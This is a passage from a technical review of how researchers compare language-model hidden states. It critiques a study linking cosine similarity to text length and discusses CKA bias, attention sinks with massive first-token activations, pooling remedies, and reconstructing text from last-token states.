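The slope can't show whether Python is a hub, because that claim is about Python's average proximity and the slope only describes how proximity differs between problems. Adding 0.1 to every value would make all three rows positive without changing the slope or the explained variance. A high explained variance also doesn't mean that the effect is large. The three points above lie almost exactly on a line, but they are at most 0.04 apart.

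Length ratio is also a poor test of the formula, because the formula depends on each length separately. With $\rho = 41$, texts of 100 and 50 tokens have an expected cosine of 0.62, and texts of 100 and 200 tokens 0.77, though the length ratio is 0.5 in both cases. In the synthetic experiment, one text always had 100 tokens and the other between 100 and 333. There the formula predicts that the cosine will fall from 0.79 to 0.71 as the ratio rises to 1, the reverse of the slope in the code models. A better test would estimate $\rho$ for each model and compare each pair's predicted and actual cosines.

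Some of the association may come from differences in content rather than from averaging. A Python solution half as long as the Java one may use a built-in function where the Java program has a loop, so the two differ in content as well as length. Mitra and Kumar could have separated these explanations by pairing solutions to different problems, with the same token counts as the original pairs. If the slope stayed the same, it would be an effect of length. If it disappeared, differences in content would be the more likely cause.

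### Translated sentences and captions

Mitra and Kumar tested whether the association extends beyond code by running 442 English–French and 428 English–German sentence pairs through Mistral 7B. The pairs came from WMT, a public collection of translations. Length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine for French and 33% for German.

These figures are more modest, and they have the same weakness as the code results. Sentences with very different lengths are more likely to be loose or partial translations, and the difference in meaning would itself lower their similarity. The experiment also can't show that English appears privileged because of its short tokenization. That would require comparing English–French similarity with German–French similarity, but every pair in the data includes English.

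In a further test, Mitra and Kumar used CLIP, a model that maps images and captions to vectors in the same space. They paired 400 artificial captions of varying length with one image of random noise. Length explained 21% of the variance in a caption's cosine with the image when they represented the caption by the vector at its end marker, as CLIP normally does, but less than 1% when they averaged over the caption's tokens instead.

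They see this as support for their theory because CLIP's training reduces anisotropy, which they say makes $\rho$ small. But lower anisotropy makes $\rho$ larger, so the formula doesn't explain the result in this way. The formula may not even apply, since it assumes that both vectors are averages of tokens from the same distribution, and one of these vectors came from an image. The test does show that averaging isn't always more sensitive to length than reading a single token.

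### Centered kernel alignment as a remedy

Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing mean-pooled cosine with linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. To calculate it for two texts, a researcher first picks $n$ tokens that correspond in both. The hidden states from one text form the rows of a matrix $X$, and those from the other form the rows of $Y$. The researcher subtracts the average row from each matrix and computes

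$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same number results from making a table of the products between all pairs of tokens in one text, $XX^{\top}$, making another for the other text, and taking the cosine between the two tables. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, the centering step removes the influence of differences in the mean.

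CKA measures whether tokens with similar hidden states in one text also have similar hidden states in the other. It never compares a French hidden state with an English one directly. If the French hidden states were the English ones, all rotated the same way into a different part of the space, CKA would still be 1. It is therefore a poor test of whether a model places French hidden states close to English ones.

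#### Which changes leave CKA the same

Rotating all vectors of one text or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA. Other invertible linear transformations, such as stretching one direction, generally do change it, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes. Shifting the vectors along $\mu$ isn't a linear transformation, and it leaves CKA unchanged only because of the centering. Mitra and Kumar are wrong to state that CKA is invariant to all invertible linear transformations and that this shift is one of them.

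If CKA had the invariance they attribute to it, it would be useless for their data. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019), which introduced CKA for comparing neural networks, showed that no measure with this invariance is meaningful when the vectors have more dimensions than there are data points. Mistral's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and a sentence pair shares far fewer tokens than that.

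Mitra and Kumar give the CKA formula without the centering step. This could be shorthand, since *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* gives it the same way. But they also list as a limitation that linear CKA is not invariant to translation, which is true only without centering. Without centering, a large shared mean makes the entries of both tables nearly equal and pushes the score towards 1.

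Their results point to a similar problem. For CodeLlama 7B they report the slope of Python proximity on length ratio under three measures:

| Measure | Variance explained by all three predictors | Slope for length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled cosine | 72% | +0.86 |
| RV coefficient | 30% | +0.51 |
| Linear CKA | 13% | −0.37 |

The RV coefficient is an older statistic that equals linear CKA on centered data, as the definition in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) shows. The two therefore shouldn't yield slopes of opposite sign on the same tokens. Mitra and Kumar must have centered the data for only one of them, used different tokens, or departed from the standard definition in some other way. Until someone finds out which, the change of sign under CKA is hard to interpret.

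Even taken at face value, the slope doesn't make Python an outlier rather than a hub, as they suggest it does, because a slope doesn't determine the average level. The comparison with cosine also changes both the similarity measure and the set of tokens. The cosine uses all tokens of both texts, while CKA uses only the matched ones, which are equal in number on each side. Computing mean-pooled cosine on only the matched tokens would show whether the improvement comes from CKA or from averaging over equal numbers of tokens.

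#### Few tokens in many dimensions

For the translated sentences, Mitra and Kumar matched tokens by spelling and required at least three matches per pair. Tokens spelled the same in English and French are mostly names, numbers and punctuation. Mitra and Kumar acknowledge that this selection could affect the results, but a more serious problem is that three points are too few for CKA in a space of this size.

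With three points in each set, CKA compares the shapes of two triangles. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated random points are all nearly the same distance apart. Both triangles are therefore almost equilateral, and CKA is almost 1 even though the two sets are unrelated.

For random vectors whose $d$ dimensions are independent and equally variable, the size of this bias follows from two averages. With variance 1, the product of the two centered tables has an expected value of $d^2(n-1)$, and the squared size of each table has an expected value of $d(n-1)(d+n)$. The expected CKA is therefore about

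$$\frac{d^2(n-1)}{d(n-1)(d+n)} = \frac{d}{d+n}$$

| Matched tokens ($d = 4096$) | 3 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA of unrelated random vectors | 0.9993 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.804 |

CKA therefore also depends on length, because length affects the number of matched tokens. For unrelated vectors, CKA falls as that number grows. Mitra and Kumar conclude that CKA is immune to length because it stayed flat in their synthetic experiment, but the shorter text in that experiment always had 100 tokens. If they matched all 100, the number of matched tokens never changed, and CKA would have been about 0.98 for every pair of unrelated sequences.

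*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) warns that ordinary CKA can be high even for random representations when there are many dimensions and few samples. Adding noise to averaged hidden states raised ordinary CKA in the paper's tests. The paper instead uses a debiased version, which stayed near the level expected without any real correspondence.

Debiased CKA is undefined for a pair with three matched tokens. Its formula, which *MIRCID* (2026), a study of drug mechanisms, writes out in full, divides by $n(n-3)$. When $n = 3$, the terms in the numerator also cancel, leaving zero divided by zero. With four or five tokens the formula works, but the estimate is very noisy. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found another problem with debiased CKA, which is that a popular estimator can be far too low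 when researchers record only a sample of the neurons. This is less relevant here because anyone with access to a language model can read every entry of a hidden state.

Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so their bias is smaller than that of the random vectors in the table, by an amount that depends on the model and the layer. Shuffling the matches so that each English token is paired with the wrong French one would provide a baseline for the actual data.

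#### One very large token

Mitra and Kumar report an average CKA of 0.9997 for both English–French and English–German, with a standard deviation across sentence pairs of about 0.001 or less. They conclude that the model's representations of these languages have almost completely converged. The small number of tokens could produce such values, and so could the first token.

Suppose that five matched tokens differ along a single direction, and that the first, which is often an outlier, has the value 100 in both texts:

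| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Text B | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Along one direction, CKA is the squared correlation. For tokens 2 to 5 it is 0, so a token's value in text A doesn't help predict its value in text B. With token 1 included, it is 0.9997. (The chosen numbers give the reported figure by coincidence.) Centering doesn't remove this effect, because subtracting the mean doesn't change the distance between token 1 and the other tokens.

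Mitra and Kumar do not specify whether they counted Mistral's start marker, which has the same hidden state in every text, as a shared token. No one seems to have published a study of how much a first token with a huge hidden state raises CKA within a text, so this is only a possible cause. Recomputing the values without the first token would be a quick check.

The scores for code also vary in a way that convergence doesn't easily explain. The average CKA between Python and the other languages is 0.997 in CodeLlama 13B but only 0.650 in CodeLlama 7B. It is 0.913 in Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and 0.523 in the version of CodeLlama 7B with additional Python training. Differences this large could arise if a few values dominate in some models but not in others.

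For translated sentences, length ratio explained less than 1% of the variance in CKA, which Mitra and Kumar present as proof that the remedy works. But if some mechanical cause holds all scores near 0.9997, they can hardly vary with length, and the same result would appear whether or not CKA handles length well.

### What two studies of English as a pivot measured

Mitra and Kumar name several studies whose conclusions they doubt because of mean-pooled cosine. They incorrectly write that Wendler and colleagues used it on parallel inputs and that Schut and colleagues treated it as their main measure.

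Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 models prompts in which the next word was obvious, such as a list of French words with Chinese translations that stops before the last translation. At each layer, they took the hidden state of only the last token and applied the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into next-word probabilities as if it came from the final layer. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither language stood out in layers 1 to 40. In layers 41 to 70, the correct word was more probable in English than in Chinese, and in the last ten layers it was more probable in Chinese.

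They used a cosine to measure the angle between the last token's hidden state and the vectors that the model uses to score possible next words, to find out how much of the hidden state was relevant to the next word. This procedure doesn't average over the tokens of a text, so the formula for averages doesn't apply to it.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) also applied the logit lens to sentences that four models generated in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in two of the models, grammatical words such as articles often did not. They also added vectors to the hidden states to steer the models towards a topic, and vectors computed from English text worked better than those from text in the output language. As a side result, they report that steering vectors from different languages were fairly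 similar by cosine.

Tokenization could still have influenced both studies in other ways. Wendler and colleagues found that the detour through English was less pronounced when they asked the model to repeat a Chinese word. They suggest this may be because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. Schut and colleagues list differences in token count as a limitation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the words in their dataset averaged 1.39 tokens in English, 1.80 in Mandarin and 2.12 in German. In Mixtral, they averaged 1.31 in English and 3.52 in Mandarin, a wider gap. These differences make it harder to compare languages token by token, which is a different problem from the one Mitra and Kumar describe.

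### Length effects in text-embedding models

Researchers had already found length effects in similarity scores, mainly in text-embedding models. These models turn a whole text into one vector, often by mean pooling, so that programs such as search engines can compare texts by cosine. Developers usually fine-tune them with contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart.

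Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, lengthened texts without changing their meaning by repeating them 100 times. They used MiniLM, a small encoder, which they had fine-tuned on pairs of Quora questions that averaged 14 tokens. The repetition raised the cosine between "What is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" from 0.06 to 0.42. For a pair with similar meanings, about natural language processing and computational linguistics, the cosine rose from 0.50 to 0.63. Cosines also generally rose on a standard set of sentence pairs.

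Averaging alone cannot explain this. A repeated text contains no new tokens, so if every copy kept the hidden states of the original, the average would be exactly the same. The hidden states themselves must have changed. Xiao and colleagues attribute the change to a special marker at the start of the text, which the repetition does not copy. If $S$ is the sum of all unnormalised attention weights in the original text and $l_c$ is the marker's weight, then repeating the text $k$ times multiplies the attention to every other word, summed over its copies, by

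$$\frac{S}{S - \frac{k-1}{k}\,l_c}$$

If the marker receives 20% of the attention in the original text, repeating the text 100 times raises each word's share by about a quarter. Words with a large share gain the most in absolute terms. In a fine-tuned model, these tend to be the words that carry the topic, and the hidden states of the other tokens move closer to theirs. The derivation ignores position encoding, a simplification that is easier to justify for fine-tuned encoders than for the models in the code experiments.

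In MiniLM *without* fine-tuning, repetition had the opposite effect and made the texts less similar. That model was anisotropic, so by Mitra and Kumar's reasoning its cosines should have risen with length. Repetition is an unusual way to lengthen a text and doesn't test their formula, but the result shows that changes in the hidden states can outweigh the effect of averaging. The direction of a length effect in one model also doesn't reliably predict its direction in another.

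The fine-tuned model spread its vectors evenly over the space only for texts about as long as those in its training set, and longer texts clustered together. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained models to give a text and its repeated version the same vector, which made the models less sensitive to repetition.

Mean pooling may do less damage in such models than one would expect. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, examined what gets lost when two texts have different sets of token vectors but similar averages. They first scale each text so that its average has length 1. Then they calculate

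$$\text{SOCM} = (1 - d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$$

where $d_\mu$ is the distance between the two averages and $d_\Sigma$ the distance between the two covariance matrices, which describe how the tokens spread around their average. Both distances run from 0 to 1. A high score means that the averages are close although the tokens are spread out differently, so pooling has hidden a difference.

They computed this score for all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 Wikipedia texts. It was 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE base, a text-embedding model derived from it. Contrastive fine-tuning also lowered the score in most of the other models they tested, but in one version of MiniLM the score rose from 0.242 to 0.313.

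Hara and colleagues trace the low scores to tokens that lie close to the average of their own text. The averaging effect should also be weak for these texts, because there is little noise to cancel. In the content model, $\sigma^2 d$ is small compared with $\|\mu + a(x)\|^2$, so adding tokens hardly moves the average. Their measure assumes that the ratio of $\sigma^2 d$ to $\|\mu + a(x)\|^2$ is at most 2. At a ratio of 2, two texts of 100 tokens with the same content would have a cosine of 0.98, and shortening one of them to 50 tokens would lower it to 0.97. But the shift in attention that Xiao and colleagues found can still occur when noise is low, and it moves the tokens of a longer text towards each other before averaging.

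## First tokens that distort averages and feature comparisons

The first token of a text usually has an unusual hidden state, whatever word it is. This distorts averages and can mislead researchers who compare single tokens. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, for example, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3 8B represents nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech. They found that some internal features that seemed to respond to the pronoun "I" actually responded to whichever token came first.

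### Features that moved from "I" to "1"

The study uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few features in a dictionary of 131,072. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable property. The hidden states come from the last layer before the output. A feature "fires" on a token if the autoencoder uses it to rebuild that token's hidden state.

Bondielli and colleagues used GUM, an English corpus of about 252,000 tokens with labels for 17 parts of speech. For each label, they trained a probe on the features and ranked them by their weight in the probe. They kept only as many top-ranked features as were needed for 95% of the tokens with that label to activate at least one. Together, the 17 groups contain 498 features.

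Bondielli and colleagues also tested the groups on short sentences built from templates, such as "I see the dog", "I walk" and "There is a dog". On average, the groups fired on 94% of the tokens they were supposed to detect, but only 19% of their detections were correct. The researchers noticed that some of the features seemed to mark the first token. In most templates the first token is "I", so we can't tell from these sentences whether the features respond to pronouns or to the first position.

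They therefore put "1." before every sentence and ran the model again. The features that had fired on "I" now fired on "1". It's unclear how many features moved, because the text says that all of those on the pronoun did, while a figure caption says that several did. The paper prints one example and reports that the other sentences behaved the same way.

Pronouns often open English sentences, which is probably why first-token features ended up in the pronoun group. A probe can use first position as a clue that a token is a pronoun. Position could also confound comparisons of paired texts. In "I saw the cat" and "Yesterday I saw the cat", first-token features would disappear from "I" in the second version, and a researcher might conclude that the adverb had changed how the model represents the pronoun.

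### How the first token's hidden state grows

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few entries of a few hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. It counts an entry as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

| Model | Largest entry | Median entry | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
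| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | First token, first period or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | First token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | First token, delimiters, words such as "and" and "of" |

A hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries. If they are roughly normally distributed with a median size of 0.2, an ordinary token has a norm (vector length) of about 20. The first token's two largest entries alone give it a norm of about 3,000.

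Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise. In each layer, the attention block and the feed-forward block (the small network that follows attention) both add their output to the hidden state. The first token's hidden state starts out about as large as those of other tokens. Then one or two early feed-forward blocks add very large values to a few of its entries. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second of 32 layers. Later blocks add far less to these entries, so the values stay almost the same until a block near the end mostly cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.

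The first token is special because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which turns its hidden state towards a direction $s$ that the early feed-forward block amplifies. For each affected entry, the block's output is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta$$

where $h$ is the hidden state after the model has rescaled it to length $\sqrt{d}$, $\theta$ is its angle to $s$, and $\lambda$ is a large constant. Because of the square, a token with a cosine of 0.5 gets 100 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.05. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also tried every token in the vocabulary as the first token. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so at other positions.

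All affected entries respond to almost the same direction, so they grow together in fixed proportions. The four largest values that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for Llama 2 7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. These fit the pattern, since the first is about 1.7 times the second and the third is about 1.7 times the fourth.

The model rescales every hidden state to the same norm before each block. For the first token, the two huge entries make up nearly all of that norm, and the part that distinguishes "The" from "I" shrinks to less than 1% of it. The block therefore receives almost the same first-token vector in every text.

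Attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, turn this vector into a nearly constant key. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that in Llama 3 8B this key has a small norm, but its angle to later tokens' queries is small enough that it still gets high scores. This makes the first token an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention. It contributes little to the head's output because its value vector, which the head passes on, also has a small norm.

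Gu and colleagues count the heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads do so. This percentage tends to fall as texts get longer, so they fixed the length at 64 tokens. Comparing sinks between paired texts also requires a fixed length. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 80% for Llama 3.1 405B, but describes it in one place as the share of attention that goes to the start marker and in another as the share of heads with strong sinks.

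Massive activations also occur in recent models, but not always as a plateau across the middle layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that use full attention in only some of their layers, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. In these models, the activations peak just before each full-attention layer. In one small test model with full attention in every twelfth layer, they dropped between peaks to an average of 18% of the lower of the two neighbouring peaks. With full attention in every third layer, they dropped only to 78%. Reading activations one layer earlier or later can therefore change the size of the sink considerably.

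### Why models develop sinks

Attention weights add up to one, so a head has to distribute all its attention even when no earlier token is relevant. A common explanation, discussed in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that the surplus goes to a token where it does little harm. The first token then works as a bias, a constant that the model adds regardless of the input.

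Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, and average accuracy on five tasks dropped from 69% to 37%. Accuracy didn't change when they instead set the activations to their average over 100 texts, so the model relies on these values but not on how they vary between texts. Gu and colleagues trained small models with an extra learned key in every attention head, paired with a value vector of zero. The attention sink moved from the first token to the extra key, and the massive activations disappeared.

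Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks are useful because they limit how much attention blends the hidden states of different tokens. Every attention layer does some blending, and in a deep model too much could make the tokens hard to tell apart. In Gemma 7B, they replaced a single word, such as "greatest" with "best", and measured how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they left out the start marker. Gemma normally receives that marker, so the result may partly reflect the unfamiliar input and not just the missing sink. The blending explanation is compatible with the first one, since a constant that absorbs attention would also limit blending.

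Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace both phenomena to a single layer. In Qwen3 4B, the rescaling step and the feed-forward block of layer 7 amplify the first token, and the sink appears in the next layer. This describes how massive activations arise, but sinks can also form without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of rescaling:

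| Rescaling | Largest entry | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Before and after each block | 520 | 44.7% |
| Each entry separately (DynamicTanh) | 153 | 61.0% |

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes another experiment that provides evidence against size as the cause. Preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens turned it into a sink, but enlarging its hidden state alone did not.

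Some researchers argue that a sink encodes global information, according to *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text. In a text model with causal masking, a sink later in the text could encode information about that text, but a start marker can't, because its hidden state is the same for every text.

When researchers average hidden states, the magnitude of the sink token's hidden state matters more than the sink's purpose. A model with attention sinks but no massive activations may have ordinary averages.

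### What a sink does to mean pooling

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose two texts of equal length start with the same sink, which has a norm of 1,000, and all other tokens have a norm of 10. The contents of the texts are unrelated. For simplicity, all the ordinary tokens in a text point in one direction, and the directions for the two texts are perpendicular to each other and to the sink. With $n$ tokens after the sink, the cosine between the two averages is

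$$\cos = \frac{1000^2}{1000^2 + (10n)^2} = \frac{1}{1 + (n/100)^2}$$

The similarity between the two averages is 0.99 at 10 tokens, 0.50 at 100 and 0.01 at 1,000. The shared sink makes the short texts look nearly identical, but the content of the long texts outweighs it, so they look unrelated. Similarity therefore falls with length here, whereas the averaging out of noise makes it rise with length.

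How fast the cosine falls depends on the simplifying assumption about ordinary tokens. The next table adds two variants. In one, half of each ordinary token's squared norm comes from a component that all texts share. In the other, each ordinary token points in its own random direction.

| Tokens after the sink | Same direction within a text | Half shared by all texts | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
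| 10 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.505 | 0.909 |

The cosine also depends on the ratio between the norms. In the first column, it reaches 0.5 when the number of ordinary tokens equals that ratio. This would take about 150 tokens at the ratio estimated for Llama 2 7B, but only 11 at the layer of Gemma 3 12B where the first token is 11 times the normal size.

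Both length effects may occur together in real data. Mitra and Kumar averaged their code results over the middle half of the layers of CodeLlama, which is based on Llama 2 and probably has its massive activations in those layers. If they included the first token, the sink would have worked against the effect they describe.

Paired texts have similar content, so their cosine stays higher, but a difference in length still lowers it. With the same invented numbers, two texts with identical content have a cosine of 0.996 if they have 100 and 120 ordinary tokens, and 0.95 if they have 100 and 200.

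Difference-of-means directions are more vulnerable. If "The" is the sink in the door sentences, it contributes 250 to the average of the plain version and 200 to the average of the negated one, a difference of 50. The other tokens can contribute at most 15.5 to the difference, even if negation reverses every one. A direction computed from many such pairs would therefore mostly reflect length, yet it would look very reliable because the sink is nearly the same in every text.

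### Sinks in other places

Excluding the first token solves this only in models where it is the only sink. In Llama 2 7B, the first period or line break is also a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that delimiters attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, much like a first token. The early feed-forward block then amplifies them in the same way.

If only one version of a text ends with a period, the period can reverse the usual effect of length. Suppose the larger pair of massive activations in Llama 2 7B belongs to the first token and the smaller pair to the period, so that the first token is a sink with a norm of about 3,040 and the period is a sink with a norm of about 930. In a ten-token sentence without a period, the first token contributes about 304 to the average. Adding an ordinary eleventh token would reduce this to 277. Adding a period instead would bring the combined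 contribution of the two sinks to about 361, because they point in almost the same direction.

Chat templates can add sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that two template tokens in DeepSeek-14B behaved like ordinary tokens up to layer 22, after which their representations grew almost as large as the start marker's. The same text can therefore have more sinks in a chat prompt than as plain text.

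Repeated tokens are another case. If a text consists of one token repeated many times, every position attends to identical vectors, and a weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector again. Gu and colleagues proved that with rotary encoding, all these tokens have the same hidden state as the first. They all develop massive activations, and the attention spreads over them. Here is the percentage of heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention, for three kinds of text:

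| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

GPT-2 XL is different because it adds a position vector to each token, so the copies aren't identical.

A repeated token can come to resemble a first token even when the repetition starts later in the text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) put a start marker and a short phrase before 500 copies of a word. By the last copies, the first attention layer of Llama 2 gave nearly the same output as for that word alone at the start of a text. The norms of the repeated tokens grew with the number of copies and approached the norm of the start marker. Both norms fell when Yona and colleagues switched off the few neurons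 that amplified them. A long run of one filler token is therefore a poor way to lengthen a text, because the filler tokens may become sinks.

Training can move the sink too. When Gu and colleagues trained a small model on texts whose first two tokens were random, the sink shifted to the second position.

### With and without a start marker

In models without a start marker, such as Qwen3 4B, the first token is the sink. Shi and colleagues ran several inputs from different tasks through Qwen3 4B and found that after layer 7, the first token's hidden state was nearly the same for all of them.

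This can be compatible with the finding of Ruscio and colleagues that in Qwen 2.5 3B, the identity of the first word explained most of the variation in what two attention heads passed on. A vector can be nearly constant while its small remaining variation depends on the word. The first word also still has a distinct hidden state in the layers before the amplification. Replacing the first word can therefore have some effect on the rest of the text even though the sink itself looks the same.

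Some software adds the marker automatically and some doesn't, so the same model can produce different hidden states for the same text. In the door sentences, "The" is an ordinary second token when the marker is present but becomes the sink when it is absent. If a researcher extracts one set of texts with the marker and another without, token positions in the two sets are also misaligned by one.

This makes the result for "I" harder to explain. Bondielli and colleagues say they gave Llama 3 8B the raw sentences using its own tokenizer, but they don't say whether the tokenizer added a start marker. If it didn't, "I" was the sink, and its massive activations would still have been present, because Llama 3 8B removes them only in its final feed-forward block. If it did, "I" was the second token, and the features must have marked the first word after the start marker. Checking the norm of the hidden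 state for "I" would show which case applies, but the features depend on position in both.

### What the remedies leave unrepaired

The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out of the average. This loses no information about the text if the token is a start marker, but it drops a word if the text has no such marker, which is a problem when the two versions differ in their opening. Excluding the first token doesn't remove sinks at delimiters or template tokens, or change the later hidden states, which the model has already computed with the sink present. With the first-token sink excluded, averaging out noise may be the only remaining effect of length, so a cosine that used to fall with length may start to rise.

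Detecting sinks by their size catches those outside the first position. The threshold of Sun, Chen and colleagues applies to single entries of a hidden state and works for the models they studied, including GPT-2. A threshold on a token's whole norm has to be set separately for each model, because the first token's norm is about 150 times the ordinary one in the estimate for Llama 2 7B, but only about ten times in GPT-2, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* instead looks for tokens whose hidden state has a cosine above 0.95 with that of the start marker. This method requires a start marker or another known sink for comparison. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that one existing detection rule flags far too many tokens in the deeper layers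 of multimodal models.

A rule that identifies sinks by the attention they receive can depend on text length. Su, Zhang and colleagues define a sink as a token whose total attention exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. Each token distributes attention weights that add up to 1, so in a text of $L$ tokens the average total is 1 and no token can receive more than $L$. A text of fewer than 1,000 tokens therefore can't contain a sink if the factor is 1,000.

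Detection can also remove more tokens from one version than from the other. If a paraphrase has a comma that counts as a sink and the original has none, two texts of equal length will have different numbers of tokens left. In the hybrid models that Su, Sun and colleagues studied, the token with the largest entry often changed from layer to layer, so a separate check at each layer could exclude different tokens. They avoided this by choosing one token per text based on attention and following it through all layers.

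Another option is to rescale every token to the same norm before averaging. This keeps all tokens and needs no threshold. Here is how it compares with excluding the first token in the example of two unrelated texts:

| Tokens after the sink | Plain average | First token excluded | Each token rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.0001 |

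Rescaling removes nearly all of the sink's influence in long texts. In very short ones, the shared first token still produces some similarity, and the amount depends on length. Rescaling also discards any information in the norms of ordinary tokens and gives a comma the same weight as a noun.

Finally, a researcher can put the same prefix before every text, as Bondielli and colleagues did, and leave its tokens out of the analysis. Under causal masking, the prefix has the same hidden states in every text, and it takes over the role of the first token even if the texts' opening words differ. In Llama 2 7B, a prefix such as "1." may also keep later periods from becoming sinks, because only the first period in a text becomes one. In models such as Mistral 7B, commas and other delimiters can also be sinks, and the prefix does not remove those later in the text.

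A prefix such as "1." can influence how the model processes the text, since it suggests the start of a list. It also adds the same number of tokens to both versions, so the difference in length doesn't change. Every token after an inserted word is still one position later than its counterpart.

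## Last-token readings as texts grow longer

A last-token readout usually keeps the first token's huge values out of the comparison, but it represents the whole text with one fixed-size vector, however long the text is. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a text another model can reconstruct from that vector. The reconstructions were less exact for longer texts, so when paired texts differ in length, their last-token vectors don't preserve them in equal detail.

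### Reconstructing a text from one hidden state

Zhao and colleagues run a passage through a target model and keep only $h$, the hidden state of the last token at one layer, usually the tenth. A small network called an adapter turns $h$ into $k$ vectors, which a second model, the decoder, receives as if they were the input embeddings of $k$ tokens. The $i$-th vector is

$$x_i = \text{LN}\big(W_s h + g_i\,\tilde{x}_i\big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,k$$

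Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the $i$-th slice of the output of a two-layer network applied to $h$, and $g_i$ is its learned weight. The term $W_s h$ passes on $h$ itself, and $\text{LN}$ rescales the result. The decoder then generates its reconstruction one token at a time.

The training data are 640,000 passages cut at random from Wikipedia articles. At each step, the decoder gets the adapter's vectors and the correct beginning of the passage, and training adjusts the adapter to make the correct next token more probable. The decoder doesn't change. Fine-tuning it as well improved word recovery by only 0.03.

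A fluent decoder could get some words right by guessing. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues trained an adapter on hidden states paired with unrelated passages. Their score, based on the longest word sequence that two texts share in the same order, fell from 0.474 to 0.076. When they asked for the original words in reverse order, the score was still 0.410. Most of what the decoder recovers therefore comes from the hidden state.

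### How recovery changes with length

Zhao and colleagues used the same model as target and decoder, trained a separate adapter for each text length, and tested it on 1,000 new passages. ROUGE-1 measures overlap in single words, and ROUGE-2 measures overlap in two-word sequences. For the last three columns, GPT-4.1-mini rated how well the reconstruction preserved sentence structure, named entities and topic. All scores run from 0 to 1.

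| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Structure | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
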